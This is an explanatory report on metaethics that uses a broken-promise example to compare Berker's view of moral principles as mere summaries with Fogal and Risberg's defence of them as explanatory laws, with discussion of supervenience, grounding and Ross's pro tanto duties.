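# Bridge principles between non-normative and normative facts, and whether they can be learned

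## What a bridge principle is

A bridge principle is a general claim that connects non-normative facts with normative ones. Normative facts concern what is right, wrong, good, bad or required, or what people have reason to do. Non-normative facts can be stated without any of these notions, for example that an act caused pain or that somebody signed a contract. "Breaking a promise is wrong" is a bridge principle, and so is "an act is right if and only if it maximizes happiness". Moral philosophers argue about which of these principles are true. In metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the status of moral claims in general, philosophers ask whether a true bridge principle helps to make particular acts right or wrong, or only describes facts that would hold without it. The answer bears on what a person or machine could learn from a set of cases with moral verdicts.

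### One broken promise

Ann promises Ben a lift to the station on Saturday morning. On Saturday she stays in bed, and Ben takes a taxi.

"Ann's act broke a promise" states a particular non-normative fact. It is particular because it concerns one act at one time, and non-normative because a witness could report it without taking any view on whether Ann behaved badly. "Ann's act was wrong, at least to some extent" states a particular normative fact. The bridge principle, "any act that breaks a promise is wrong, at least to some extent", is general because it doesn't refer to Ann or to any particular time. This kind of generality is about the only requirement that writers on the subject agree on. As Berker notes in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, almost everyone holds that a moral principle must not refer to a particular person, time or place, unless the reference can be paraphrased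 away. Writers disagree about other requirements, such as whether a principle may carry an "other things being equal" clause.

In *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, Väyrynen distinguishes normative facts from non-normative facts that are *normatively relevant*. That I kicked your shins for fun is a non-normative fact, but it is normatively relevant because it is the reason why my act was wrong. The normative fact is that the act was wrong. Similarly, the fact that Ann broke a promise matters to the moral assessment of what she did, but it is not itself a normative fact. Väyrynen also uses "fact" in a thin sense, on which "it is a fact that Ann acted wrongly" adds nothing to "Ann acted wrongly", so people who doubt that morality is part of the fabric of the world can use the vocabulary too.

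The words "at least to some extent" mean that the principle is about *pro tanto* wrongness. An act is *pro tanto* wrong when something about it counts against doing it, even if something else outweighs that. Suppose that Ann stayed away because she was driving an injured neighbour to hospital. Most people would think that she did the right thing, but that the promise still counted against it, so that she owes Ben an explanation and perhaps the taxi fare. The idea comes from W. D. Ross, whose own term was "prima facie". In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) apologized for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory, and he meant an objective feature of the situation. He compared it with gravitation. A body subject to one force tends to move in a certain direction, but its actual path depends on all the forces acting on it. Likewise, one component of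 an act's nature can make it tend to be wrong, but whether it is wrong overall depends on its whole nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists a further, more controversial reading, on which a prima facie duty is simply a moral reason for or against an act.

The distinction between pro tanto and overall wrongness affects which principles could be true. "Every act that breaks a promise is wrong overall" is false in the case where the neighbour needs a hospital, but "Every act that breaks a promise is pro tanto wrong" can still be true. Ross could therefore hold that his principles have no exceptions while admitting that people sometimes ought to break their word. However, his principles and the facts together do not determine whether an act is right or wrong overall. Ross accepted this. He thought that no principle takes us from the various tendencies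 of an act to its rightness on the whole, just as no principle takes us from the good and bad qualities of a poem to its beauty.

A utilitarian, by contrast, offers the overall principle that an act is required if and only if it maximizes happiness. Ross objected to views of this type, including those that count other goods besides happiness. In his example, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while some other act would produce 1,001 units for a stranger to whom I have promised nothing. He thought it was not self-evident that I should do the second. In what follows, the principle about promises is always the pro tanto one.

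### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers start by reasoning about what is the case and then slide into claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second kind of claim follows from the first. Ann's case illustrates his complaint.

> Ann's act broke a promise.
> Therefore Ann's act was pro tanto wrong.

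Somebody who accepts the first line and denies the second may be callous, but he does not contradict himself. The argument is invalid as it stands. One more premise repairs it:

> Any act that breaks a promise is pro tanto wrong.
> Ann's act broke a promise.
> Therefore Ann's act was pro tanto wrong.

Now the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Taken this way, the is–ought gap is a point about inference. It does not show that wrongness is unreal or unknowable. Hume's views on those questions need separate arguments.

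Adding a premise to make the argument valid achieves rather little. "Any act that takes place on a Saturday is pro tanto wrong" would make it equally valid. The premise need not even be general, since "if Ann's act broke a promise, then it was pro tanto wrong" closes the gap only for her case. So the need for a further premise gives no reason to believe any particular bridge principle or to think that bridge principles explain anything. It also leaves open what supports the premise, and any attempt to derive that premise from purely non-normative ones would leave the same gap.

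John Searle, an American philosopher, thought that promises were the exception. He argued that to promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so "Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars" already implies "Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars". If he was right, the principle about promises is true by definition. That would explain what supports the principle, but the inference would still depend on it. The same argument is hard to make for "causing pain is bad", because no definition obviously makes that true.

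The repaired argument can also be read more ambitiously, as an explanation. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, proposed in the 1940s that we explain a phenomenon completely by deducing it from a general law and a statement of the particular circumstances. On that model, the three lines about Ann would explain why her act was wrong. Philosophers of science have mostly abandoned the model, and Väyrynen shows that moral examples raise problems for it too. Suppose that an act is right if and only if it maximizes happiness. Given this principle, we can deduce that an act is right from the fact that it maximizes happiness, and we can also deduce that it maximizes happiness from the fact that it is right. Both deductions are valid, but the second gets the order of explanation backwards, since hardly anyone thinks that an act maximizes happiness *because* it is right.

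### Supervenience

Logic alone does not connect the non-normative with the normative, but few philosophers think that the two can vary independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it exactly matched this one in the sum, the method, the trust his customers placed in him, what he did with the money and every consequence. Likewise, if another person on another Saturday did something that matched Ann's act in every non-normative respect, that act would be pro tanto wrong too.

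*Supervenience* is the name for this connection: two things cannot differ normatively without differing in some non-normative respect. Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, state the strong form of the thesis in symbols:

(∀F in M)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in N)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

M is the family of moral properties, and N is the family of natural properties, which are used here as the non-normative ones. The box stands for metaphysical necessity, or truth in every way the world could have been. The formula means that if something has a moral property F, it also has some natural property G such that, necessarily, whatever has G has F.

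Without the box, the claim is much weaker. It still ties wrongness to some natural property within each possible world, but that property could differ between worlds, so that wrongness went with failing to maximize happiness in one and with failing Kant's test of the categorical imperative in another. Most of the debate in metaethics is about the stronger claim. Some philosophers doubt that the necessity is metaphysical and propose a weaker *normative necessity* for moral principles. Philosophers also disagree about which properties belong in the base. If it includes all properties, the thesis becomes trivial, because a normative difference would itself be a difference in the base.

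If F is pro tanto wrongness and x is Ann's act, G could be the property of breaking a promise. But N also contains conjunctions of natural properties, and an enormous conjunction that covers her intentions, Ben's expectations, the weather and the price of the taxi would satisfy the formula just as well. Strong supervenience guarantees that some necessary truth of the form "whatever is G is wrong" covers each wrong act, but G may be too long for anybody to state and may include irrelevant properties. So even particularists, who deny that morality depends on a stock of principles, can usually accept strong supervenience.

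Supervenience also does not explain why anything is wrong. Every family of properties supervenes on itself, since there can be no moral difference without a moral difference. If covariation amounted to explanation, moral facts would explain themselves. Väyrynen also uses an example from earlier work by Michael DePaul, in which God is a utilitarian. Suppose that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it maximizes happiness, and that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if God commands it. Both features then accompany rightness in every possible world. But "it is right because it maximizes happiness" and "it is right because God commands it" are rival accounts of what makes acts right, and someone who knew every pattern of covariation would still not know which to believe.

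Fogal and Risberg quote the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who called supervenience a "surface" relation, a pattern that suggests some deeper dependence behind it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers widely agree that supervenience does not fully capture the sort of determination they care about.

### Grounding

The deeper relation is called *grounding*. In everyday language it is expressed by "because", and other expressions for it are "in virtue of" and "makes it the case that". Berker gives the example of a boy who cannot legally vote because he is only eight. Given the law, his lack of a vote consists in his being that age; his age does not cause it in the way that a virus causes a fever. Fogal and Risberg use a red barn to separate the two senses of "because". The barn is red because somebody painted it yesterday, which is a cause. It is also red because it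 is crimson, which is a ground, and this makes it red now regardless of who painted it or when.

A *full* ground suffices by itself for what it grounds, and a *partial* ground contributes to it. The fact that a ball is crimson fully grounds the fact that it is red. It only partially grounds the fact that the ball is red and round, which also depends on the ball's shape.

Ross did not use the word "grounding", but he relied on the relation throughout. He wrote that an act tends to be wrong "in virtue of being the breaking of a promise", and added that this relation is not causal and involves no succession in time. He compared it to the way the attributes of a mathematical figure are connected. He held generally that moral properties are "resultant", meaning that things have them only in virtue of having other properties.

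This thesis is very plausible for particular acts, but it is far less clear that it extends to general moral facts. Fogal and Risberg complain that philosophers often conflate the two. Something must make Ann's act wrong, but a philosopher may hold that nothing further explains why breaking promises is pro tanto wrong.

Väyrynen's *Grounding and Normative Explanation* begins with a tension that the thesis leaves even for particular acts. Normative facts do not seem to be brute; non-normative facts anchor them. Yet it is an equally familiar thought that nobody can fully explain a normative fact in purely non-normative terms. Both thoughts are plausible in Ann's case. Her act was wrong because she broke a promise, which looks like a complete answer until one asks why breaking a promise should make an act wrong. If the broken promise is a full ground, no principle needs to be added, but if it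 is only a partial ground, something else has to contribute, and the bridge principle is the obvious candidate.

We cannot tell from ordinary speech whether "It was wrong because she had promised" leaves out a principle. People who explain things mention only what their listeners need. In Fogal and Risberg's example, someone who says that she bought a pet because she was lonely does not add that she wanted to stop being lonely and believed that a pet would help.

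Grounding also affects how one should word a bridge principle. Berker distinguishes two versions of the principle about promises, which in slightly adapted form are these:

- *Intensional:* Necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, it is pro tanto wrong.
- *Hyperintensional:* Necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, this makes the act pro tanto wrong.

An intensional principle specifies only which features accompany a normative property in every possible case. A hyperintensional one also specifies which features ground it. If there were a utilitarian God, who necessarily commanded exactly the acts that maximize happiness, "an act is right if and only if God commands it" and "an act is right if and only if it maximizes happiness" could both be true as intensional principles. They would conflict only if "because" were added to each. Berker thinks the hyperintensional wording is clearly better,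 and that many authors who write the intensional version mean the hyperintensional one.

His preference depends on what one wants from a principle. A *standard* specifies what makes acts right or wrong, while a *guide* helps people decide what to do. A utilitarian can hold that the only standard is maximizing happiness and still advise everybody to keep their promises without calculating, because people calculate badly. For her, "keep your promises" is a good guide but doesn't specify what fundamentally makes acts right. A guide can work by picking out features that merely accompany rightness, as long as it leads people to the right acts, but a standard has to pick out the features that make acts right. Some principles may be both, but the dispute over whether principles explain is about standards.

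Logicians use "bridge principle" more narrowly, for axioms that mix "is" and "ought" in one formula, such as the axiom that whatever ought to be the case can be the case. In the philosophy of logic, the term also covers norms that link logic to belief, for instance the norm that nobody ought to believe the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion.

### Lists, summaries and laws

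A book could correctly record every wrong act ever performed, including Ann's, and give only the acts and the verdicts. Fogal and Risberg point out that a moral theory of this kind would be incomplete, because we also want to know why those acts are wrong. This report calls such a record a *list*. If Dora breaks a promise next week and her act is not in the book, the list gives no verdict on it and no way to work one out. A longer list would have the same problem with any act it left out.

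"Any act that breaks a promise is pro tanto wrong" does cover Dora, but a principle can cover a case as a *summary* or as a *law*. A summary is general and true but plays no part in explaining its instances. If the principle is a summary, Dora's act is pro tanto wrong only because it breaks a promise, just as Ann's was, and the principle collects these separate explanations into one sentence. If it is a law, the principle itself helps to make Dora's act wrong, together with the fact that she broke her promise. *How Principles Ground* calls the law picture very natural. On this picture, you ought to send the paper by the deadline because you promised to and because you ought to keep your promises.

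A principle with hyperintensional wording, such as "because", can still be a summary rather than a law. It then summarizes what explains what, rather than which features happen to occur together. Berker calls principles *explanation-involving* when their content includes an explanatory relation, and *explanation-serving* when they themselves do some of the explaining. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about the laws of nature. Humeans hold that the laws summarize patterns in what happens, while their opponents hold that the laws govern what happens. The parallel is imperfect because Humeans about nature start from bare patterns of events, whereas Berker's summaries start from particular facts that already stand in explanatory relations.

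How people come to know a principle does not settle its status either. Ross thought that we first see that particular acts are right so far as they keep a promise, and only later, by reflection, grasp that this holds for every act of keeping a promise. He compared this to the way children learn that two and two make four from pairs of matches and pairs of balls. Learning the principle from particular cases does not show that those cases explain it, just as learning arithmetic from matches does not show that the matches make it true.

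Unlike a summary or a law, a list implies no verdict on a case it does not contain. Summaries and laws are harder to tell apart. The same sentence about promises, with "necessarily" at the front, can be either, and both ways it implies the same verdict on Ann, Dora and every possible breaker of promises. It is a law only if it is among the grounds of those verdicts. Berker argues that principles are never among the grounds, while Fogal and Risberg reply that this leaves the supervenience of the moral on the natural without a good explanation.

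## The case that bridge principles only summarize

Berker accepts that moral principles are explanation-involving, since they specify what makes acts right or wrong, and he expects little disagreement. In his 2019 paper, he argues that they are never explanation-serving. On his view, if Ann acted wrongly by breaking a promise, a moral principle doesn't help to explain why her act was wrong or why breaking the promise made it wrong.

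Berker denies that principles have an explanatory role of their own, but he allows that they can ground some facts. If the principle that breaking promises is pro tanto wrong is true, it grounds the fact that there is at least one true moral principle. It also grounds the truth of "either breaking promises is pro tanto wrong or the continuum hypothesis holds", a disjunction with an unrelated claim from set theory. Any truth can ground facts in ways like these.

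A principle could most directly help explain a moral fact by being one of its partial grounds. Berker gives the name *Principles as Partial Grounds* to the thesis that every particular moral fact has a full ground made up of a general principle and the particular non-moral facts to which the principle applies. This is the law picture stated in terms of grounds. Berker finds the thesis or a close relative in work by Gideon Rosen, T. M. Scanlon, David Enoch, G. A. Cohen and others, and complains that philosophers almost always assume it without argument.

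### The dilemma

Berker's objection turns on how one words the principle. Suppose that it is hyperintensional:

> Necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, this makes the act pro tanto wrong.

This wording leads to what he calls the Problem of Redundant Grounding. He sets it out for the principle of utility, but it carries over to Ann's promise:

1. "Makes" here means "fully makes". A moral principle specifies everything that it takes to ground the wrongness, and not just one contributing factor among others.
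2. So if the principle is true and Ann's act broke a promise, the broken promise by itself fully grounds the wrongness of her act.
3. Only facts can ground anything. So if the principle and the broken promise together fully ground the wrongness, then the principle is true and Ann did break a promise.
4. Therefore, if the principle and the broken promise together fully ground the wrongness, the broken promise fully grounds it alone.

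At best, then, the principle is a redundant partial ground. Berker doesn't object to redundant grounds in general. For example, a ball's redness and roundness together fully ground the fact that either that ball is red and round, or something is round, but its roundness alone would be enough. He finds it implausible, though, that the special contribution of moral principles is redundant in this way, with the explanation complete without it.

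The argument depends almost entirely on its first step. Someone who thinks principles are partial grounds could reply that breaking a promise only *partly* makes an act wrong. But then the principle ought to specify what else is needed, and on this view the missing ground is the principle itself. Berker discusses that reply separately.

Now suppose that the principle is intensional:

> Necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, it is pro tanto wrong.

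This wording removes the redundancy because it leaves open what grounds the wrongness. But the defender now has to claim that Ann's broken promise and this necessary connection together fully ground the wrongness of her act. Berker calls this the Problem of Implausible Grounding. He argues that one feature can necessitate another without explaining it, and gives the example of a ball that is red and round. Anything red and round must be red, but nobody would explain why the ball is red by saying that it is red and round and that red and round things must be red.

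The ball is an imperfect parallel because its redness helps to ground its being red and round, so the proposed explanation also gets the direction of grounding backwards. Berker's seminar notes, *An Application in Metaethics* (2021), avoid this defect with the example of an act that breaks a promise on a Tuesday. If the original principle is true, then necessarily any such act is pro tanto wrong. But the day is no part of what makes the act wrong, and the same is true of Saturday in Ann's case.

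These comparisons show that necessary connections do not in general explain their instances. Some may still do so, and Rosen has tried to specify which of them count as laws and can therefore act as grounds. Berker suggests that the moral case seems better than the case of the ball because, when we hear "necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, it is wrong", we silently add "because it breaks a promise". The explanation then sounds right, but the addition makes the principle hyperintensional again, and redundant.

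### A principle that cites itself

One way out is to put the principle into its own content:

> Necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, then the broken promise *and this very principle* together make the act pro tanto wrong.

The broken promise is no longer a full ground, so the principle is no longer redundant. Berker admits many readers will dismiss the idea immediately, but he spends several pages on it because he thinks more respectable replies reduce to it.

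He starts with a simpler case. Let F be the supposed fact that F grounds G, where G is some fact we can specify independently. Self-reference alone is no reason to reject F, since "this sentence has more than two words" refers to itself and is true. F's form, "X's grounding Y grounds Y", is no reason to reject it either, because some facts of that form seem to obtain. For example, the sky's being blue grounds its being coloured. That is a case of grounding, so it grounds the fact that something grounds something. This second case of grounding also grounds the fact that something grounds something.

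The trouble comes from combining the two features. If F is the fact that F grounds G, we can replace "F" inside that description with the description itself, and go on doing so forever:

F = [F grounds G] = [[F grounds G] grounds G] = [[[… grounds G] grounds G] grounds G]

The sequence never reaches anything independent that could serve as a ground. Berker compares F with the sentence "this sentence is true". If the sentence is true, things are as it describes, and if it is not true, they are not, but nothing outside the sentence determines whether it is true. He thinks we should doubt that F obtains for the same reason. The self-citing principle about promises differs from F because it is general and necessary and has a second ground, the broken promise, but Berker argues that these differences do not remove the circle.

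A more popular reply distinguishes two kinds of grounding. Kit Fine has proposed that *metaphysical* and *normative* grounding are separate relations, and that we can't define either in terms of the other or of some third relation. The principle about promises could then be that breaking a promise fully *normatively* grounds wrongness. The broken promise and the principle together would fully *metaphysically* ground that wrongness. Neither full ground would have a redundant part.

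Berker replies that this makes the explanation mysterious. Descent by blood has nothing to do with descent by doctoral supervision, so we would not expect facts about one relation to produce instances of the other. If the two kinds of grounding are equally unrelated, it is unclear why a principle about normative grounding should help to ground anything metaphysically.

The defender could bring the two relations closer together, most naturally by defining normative grounding as metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned. "The broken promise normatively grounds the wrongness" would then be short for "the broken promise, together with some principle linking promise-breaking to wrongness, metaphysically grounds the wrongness." But under this definition, the principle about promises becomes the claim that a broken promise *and a principle linking promise-breaking to wrongness*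 make an act wrong. The only plausible candidate for that linking principle is the principle about promises itself, so it cites itself after all.

The argument is less conclusive here than in the original dilemma, because it works only if nothing short of a definition suitably connects the two relations. Berker says he knows of no such weaker connection. Enoch proposes one in *How Principles Ground*, but Berker rejects it in his notes as another unexplained harmony between the two relations.

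### Principles as grounds of grounding facts

Ann's broken promise may fully ground the wrongness of her act, while the principle explains why the broken promise grounds it. Berker calls this view *Principles as Meta-Grounds*. It avoids the redundancy problem because the principle and the broken promise no longer explain the same fact.

Berker again considers both wordings. The intensional principle gives only a necessary connection. If necessary connections explained grounding facts in general, anything that necessitated another thing would also ground it. That cannot be right, because many things necessitate what they do not ground.

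For the hyperintensional wording, Berker compares the principle with a truth about colours: necessarily, if an object is black, this makes it black or blue. He thinks this general truth doesn't explain why a particular ball's being black makes *it* black or blue. To get from the general truth to the fact about the ball, one has to infer what is actually so from what is necessary, an instance from a generalization, and a consequent from a conditional. These inferences are valid, given that the ball is black, but he thinks that none of them in general follows the order of explanation. If anything, he says, instances explain generalizations.

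That last remark is natural for ordinary generalizations. "Everyone in the room is under seven feet tall" is true because of those people's heights, and it doesn't make any of them under seven feet tall. But people who believe in explanatory laws usually think a law is more than such a generalization. Berker therefore considers two proposals about what else a law might involve.

### Essences and primitive laws

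The first proposal appeals to *essences*, facts about what it is to be a thing of a certain kind. Several philosophers of grounding think that essences explain why some facts ground others. On this view, the fact that a ball is black grounds the fact that it is black or blue because it is in the nature of disjunction that a true disjunct grounds the whole. Similarly, it might be in the nature of promising, or of wrongness, that breaking promises is wrong.

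Berker tries out three versions:

- It lies in the nature of wrongness that *if an act breaks a promise, it is wrong*. This leaves out grounding, and a comparison with "and" shows the gap. It lies in the nature of conjunction that if p and q are both true, then p is true. But this does not make the conjunction a ground of p.
- It lies in the nature of wrongness that *if an act breaks a promise, this grounds its wrongness*. Berker's working hypothesis is that, apart from some purely logical cases, an essence fact can ground other things only by first grounding its own content. The content here is a generalization about all acts, so we would again need a generalization to ground its instance.
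- It lies in the nature of wrongness that *Ann's broken promise grounds the wrongness of Ann's act*. This essence fact could ground the fact about Ann. However, it refers to a particular person, so it is not a principle.

Most essentialists would want the second version, and the case against it is the weakest of the three. Berker supports his hypothesis about how essences explain by saying that he knows of no plausible counterexamples. A philosopher who thinks that essences can explain their instances directly will feel little pressure to agree.

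The other proposal is to treat moral lawhood as primitive. The principle would then be "It is a moral law that if an act breaks a promise, it is pro tanto wrong", and "it is a moral law that" could not be defined in terms of necessity, essence or anything else. The defender stipulates that moral laws provide the required explanation. They might partly ground the wrongness, or they might ground the facts about what grounds it. They might also stand in a special relation of *governing* to the grounding of the wrongness in the broken promise, without grounding either.

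Berker first argues that this operator would have to be very strange. "If an act breaks a promise, it is wrong" and "if an act breaks a promise and is not a rational number, it is wrong" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, since no act is a number. But only one of them can be a law; otherwise, not being a rational number would help make an act wrong. The operator would also have to draw finer distinctions, such as between "if an act is deceptive and harmful, it is wrong" and "if an act is deceptive, then if it is also harmful, it is wrong", which we hardly distinguish in conversation. If laws are partial grounds, the first would combine with the act's being deceptive and harmful to ground its wrongness, whereas the second would combine only with its being deceptive to ground the conditional fact that the act is wrong if it is harmful.

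So "it is a moral law that" cannot just be a phrase we put in front of an ordinary conditional. Martin Glazier has designed a formal symbol for metaphysical laws that has the right structure, and Berker considers a moral counterpart of it. Berker is suspicious because the symbol is nearly impossible to translate into English. He admits that ordinary language is not an infallible guide to reality, but he would expect it to be able to express something so basic.

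Berker's main charge is that the operator "it is a moral law that" hides a principle that cites itself. On the version where laws are partial grounds, the features that fill the gap in "it is a moral law that if an act is ___, it is wrong" must be those that, together with *that very law*, fully ground an act's wrongness. He concludes that one could express the law equally well by spelling out this role, in which case the law mentions itself as a ground. The versions on which laws ground or govern grounding facts lead to the same result. In his view, the defender makes this circularity primitive rather than avoiding it.

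In this argument, the inference from a law's explanatory role to its content is open to question. The rule that bishops move diagonally helps explain why a certain chess move is illegal, but we can state the whole rule without mentioning explanation. If moral laws are like that, the content of a law about promises can concern only promises and wrongness, and its explanatory role can be a further fact about the law. Berker would ask what makes this further fact hold, and a primitivist has little to offer in reply. But the problem would then be that the law's role is unexplained, not that the account is circular.

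### The view that remains

Berker settles on the plainest formulation of the principle, which is the hyperintensional one with "fully" added: necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, this fully makes it pro tanto wrong. It uses only necessity, ordinary generality, an ordinary "if", and full grounding.

Such a principle covers every possible act and specifies what grounds the wrongness, so it is not a list. Berker is not a particularist. He says his position does not imply that there are no true moral principles, that exceptionless principles would have to be too long to survey, or that moral thought can do without principles.

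Berker officially takes no stand on what grounds the principles themselves, and leaves the matter to whatever general theory of necessary truths of this form turns out to be right. On one candidate theory, facts about particular acts partially ground the principle. One would be the fact that Ann's broken promise made her act wrong, and there would be a similar fact for every other actual broken promise. The particular cases would then help explain the principle, which would be a summary in the full sense.

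The word "partially" is needed because facts about the promises people have actually broken could not guarantee that every *possible* broken promise is wrong, so something else would have to explain why the principle holds necessarily. Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier, who defends a related view, avoids this gap by counting possible instances as well as actual ones. *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism* (Stamatiadis-Bréhier 2024) calls principles of this kind "lists", but they are summaries in this report's terminology because they cover all possible cases.

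*Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws*, a 2007 paper by L. Robinson, similarly argues that generalizations cannot, in their own right, explain moral phenomena or ground the necessary connection between an obligation and the reason for it. But Robinson thinks that moral principles do both, and so concludes that they are not generalizations. Berker instead accepts that principles are generalizations and denies that they explain. Readers who are more confident that principles explain than that they are generalizations can therefore accept much of Berker's reasoning and reject his conclusion.

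### The comparison with laws of nature

Humeans about laws of nature also take particular facts to be more basic than general ones. Bhogal's *Humeanism about Laws of Nature* sets out the most popular version of this view, on which the laws are the axioms of the system that best balances simplicity against information about the "mosaic" of events.

Berker accepts the comparison up to a point. If particular grounding facts explain moral principles, then he and the Humean agree that patterns among particular facts explain general truths. But the patterns differ in kind. When one billiard ball strikes another and the second moves off, the Humean starts with the balls' positions and motions at successive times, and accepts no basic explanatory link between the two events beyond the mosaic of such facts.

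On Berker's view, moral principles summarize particular explanatory facts, such as the fact that Ann acted wrongly *because* she broke a promise. This fact does not reduce to a pattern in which broken promises and wrong acts occur together. So Berker has to accept facts that a Humean about nature would find as objectionable as governing laws.

Humeans hold that events explain the laws of nature, but scientists use laws to explain events, so the explanation seems circular. Bhogal reports Barry Loewer's reply that two kinds of explanation are involved: the mosaic *metaphysically* explains the laws, and the laws *scientifically* explain events in the mosaic. Berker doesn't face this problem, because he denies that moral principles explain their instances.

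Stamatiadis-Bréhier thinks that he gives up too much. A moral principle might be nothing over and above its instances and still explain one of them by *unification*, that is, by showing that the instance belongs to a larger pattern. Suppose Tony wrongly kills Anne, and his clear intention to kill an innocent person fully grounds the wrongness. According to Stamatiadis-Bréhier, this explanation alone does not let us predict that Katia's similar killing is wrong, because the same features might have a different effect in another context, so we also need the generalization. Anyone who believes that a full ground guarantees what it grounds wherever it occurs will reject this claim about Katia, but the generalization could still help us understand how the two cases fit together.

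Stamatiadis-Bréhier acknowledges that this is not a direct objection to Berker, and grants that the principle is not needed to make Tony's act wrong. The added point is that "explaining" an act's wrongness can mean something other than making the act wrong. As far as grounds are concerned, the principle is still a summary.

### What the argument assumes

Berker treats grounding as a kind of explanation. Some philosophers hold instead that grounding only *backs* explanations, much as causation backs causal ones. He thinks his argument also works on their view, because grounding is presumably the only relation that could back the explanation of a moral fact. These philosophers can read him as showing directly that principles do not ground moral facts, and indirectly that principles do not explain them. He also treats grounding as a relation between facts, but says he could rephrase everything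 with "because" as a connective between sentences.

Other assumptions matter more to Berker's 2019 argument. In *The Unity of Grounding* (2018), he argued that there is exactly one grounding relation, and this view underlies his impatience with dividing grounding into metaphysical and normative kinds. He tries not to presuppose it in the 2019 argument, but someone who already believes in two relations will be less troubled by the supposed mystery about how they interact.

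Berker also assumes that a moral law would be a fact that can be stated in a sentence. Haderlie and Litland (2024) deny this in *Grounding Legalism*. They think a law resembles a mechanism that takes the grounds as input and yields the grounded fact as output, so it is a relation rather than another fact alongside the broken promise. If so, the law isn't a ground, so it can't be a redundant one, and it has no content in which to cite itself. They add that if we reserve the word "law" for statable principles, they agree with Berker that laws play no part in grounding particular moral facts. So even if the dilemma succeeds against the principles that moral philosophers write down, something else may underlie those principles and explain particular moral facts.

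### Why non-naturalism survives

On Berker's definitions, naturalists hold that natural facts fully ground every normative fact, while non-naturalists hold that at least some normative facts have no ground at all. Particular moral facts are poor candidates for groundless facts. Berker says it would be "mystery mongering" to claim that nothing explains why what I did last week was wrong. Moral principles look much better, and non-naturalists have often supposed that all other normative facts rest on them. If principles do not help to ground particular moral facts, non-naturalism can seem to have lost its foundation.

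Berker suggests two replacements. One is that some *particular* normative facts have no ground. An act's wrongness must come from its other features, but the same may not hold for every normative relation. It is not obviously mysterious to say that what agony is like is a reason for me to avoid future agony, and that nothing further explains why. Berker suspects that this is why so many non-naturalists treat reasons as the basic normative notion. These non-naturalists must deny that the fact that gives me the reason also partly grounds its *being* a reason, and Berker thinks they would be right to deny it anyway. A fact must obtain to be a reason, but it must also obtain to be a fact that isn't a river, and nobody would say that its obtaining helps make it not a river.

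The other replacement concerns grounding facts. A non-naturalist can grant that Ann's broken promise, a natural fact, fully grounds the wrongness of her act, but hold that this grounding fact is itself normative and that no natural fact grounds it. Berker thinks that most self-described naturalists hold a view of this kind without realizing it. That is surprising, and it may reflect his definition of non-naturalism more than what naturalists believe. The proposal also faces a problem if the grounding facts are basic. Ann's broken promise made her act wrong, and Dora's broken promise will make hers wrong, but these are then two separate facts without any ground, and the principle that covers both cannot explain why breaking a promise makes the act wrong in each case.

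## Defences of principles as explanatory laws

If nothing general explains why Ann's and Dora's broken promises both make their acts wrong, the agreement between the two cases looks like luck. Fogal and Risberg build their defence of explanatory principles around this worry. They want an account that fits three claims:

- Moral facts about particular things strongly supervene on natural facts.
- Particular natural facts at least partly explain particular moral facts.
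- Moral principles are explanatory in nature.

A mere list is incomplete, which supports the last claim. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet favour laws over summaries, because Berker's principles also specify why each act is wrong. Their case for laws depends on how the three claims fit together.

### From explanatory principles to supervenience

For Fogal and Risberg, the full explanation of why Ann acted wrongly contains a natural fact, that she broke a promise, and a principle, that breaking promises is pro tanto wrong. They also assume that the basic moral principles hold with metaphysical necessity. Supervenience then follows by what they call the "Divide & Conquer" strategy:

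1. Whether an act is wrong depends only on its natural properties and on which moral principles hold.
2. Two acts that share all their natural properties do not differ in their natural properties, which is trivial.
3. The principles hold in every possible world, so they cannot hold for one act and fail for the other.
4. So two acts that share all their natural properties cannot differ in whether they are wrong.

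The word "only" in the first step matters because, as Bhogal points out in *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience*, the strategy fails if there are "free-floating" moral facts that no principle covers. Ross's principles could explain why *pro tanto* wrongness supervenes, but they do not settle whether an act is right overall, so Ross would need another explanation of why overall rightness supervenes.

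Fogal and Risberg think that rival explanations of supervenience fit poorly with their second claim. Some naturalists, for example, identify being right with maximizing happiness. This easily explains supervenience, since two acts could not differ in one without differing in the other. But then an act can hardly be right *because* it maximizes happiness, since nothing explains itself.

Fogal and Risberg's objection to Berker starts from the common assumption that a full ground necessitates what it grounds. If Ann's broken promise fully grounds the wrongness of her act, then necessarily, if her act breaks a promise, it is wrong. But this claim is about Ann's act alone, so it doesn't follow that Dora's act would be wrong if she broke a promise, even if the two acts matched in every natural respect. Berker's general principle would cover Dora. But if the principle is true only because each possible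 broken promise grounds the wrongness of the act in question, we have no reason to expect that all of them will. Supervenience would then depend on what they call "a kind of modal miracle".

Berker could appeal to a principle that Gideon Rosen calls *Formality*. Roughly, if one thing's being F fully grounds its being G, then the same is true of anything else that is F. This would let Berker infer from Ann's case to Dora's. Fogal and Risberg reply that Formality is itself a general claim. If general claims only summarize particular cases, then Formality is true only if those cases happen to fit it, and their fitting it would still be a miracle.

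This is a good objection to the view that particular grounding facts explain the principles. Berker leaves open what explains them, so he could say that Formality holds because of what grounding is. But that reply fits badly with his claim that generalizations do not ground their instances, since he would be using a general truth about grounding to explain why Dora's case must match Ann's.

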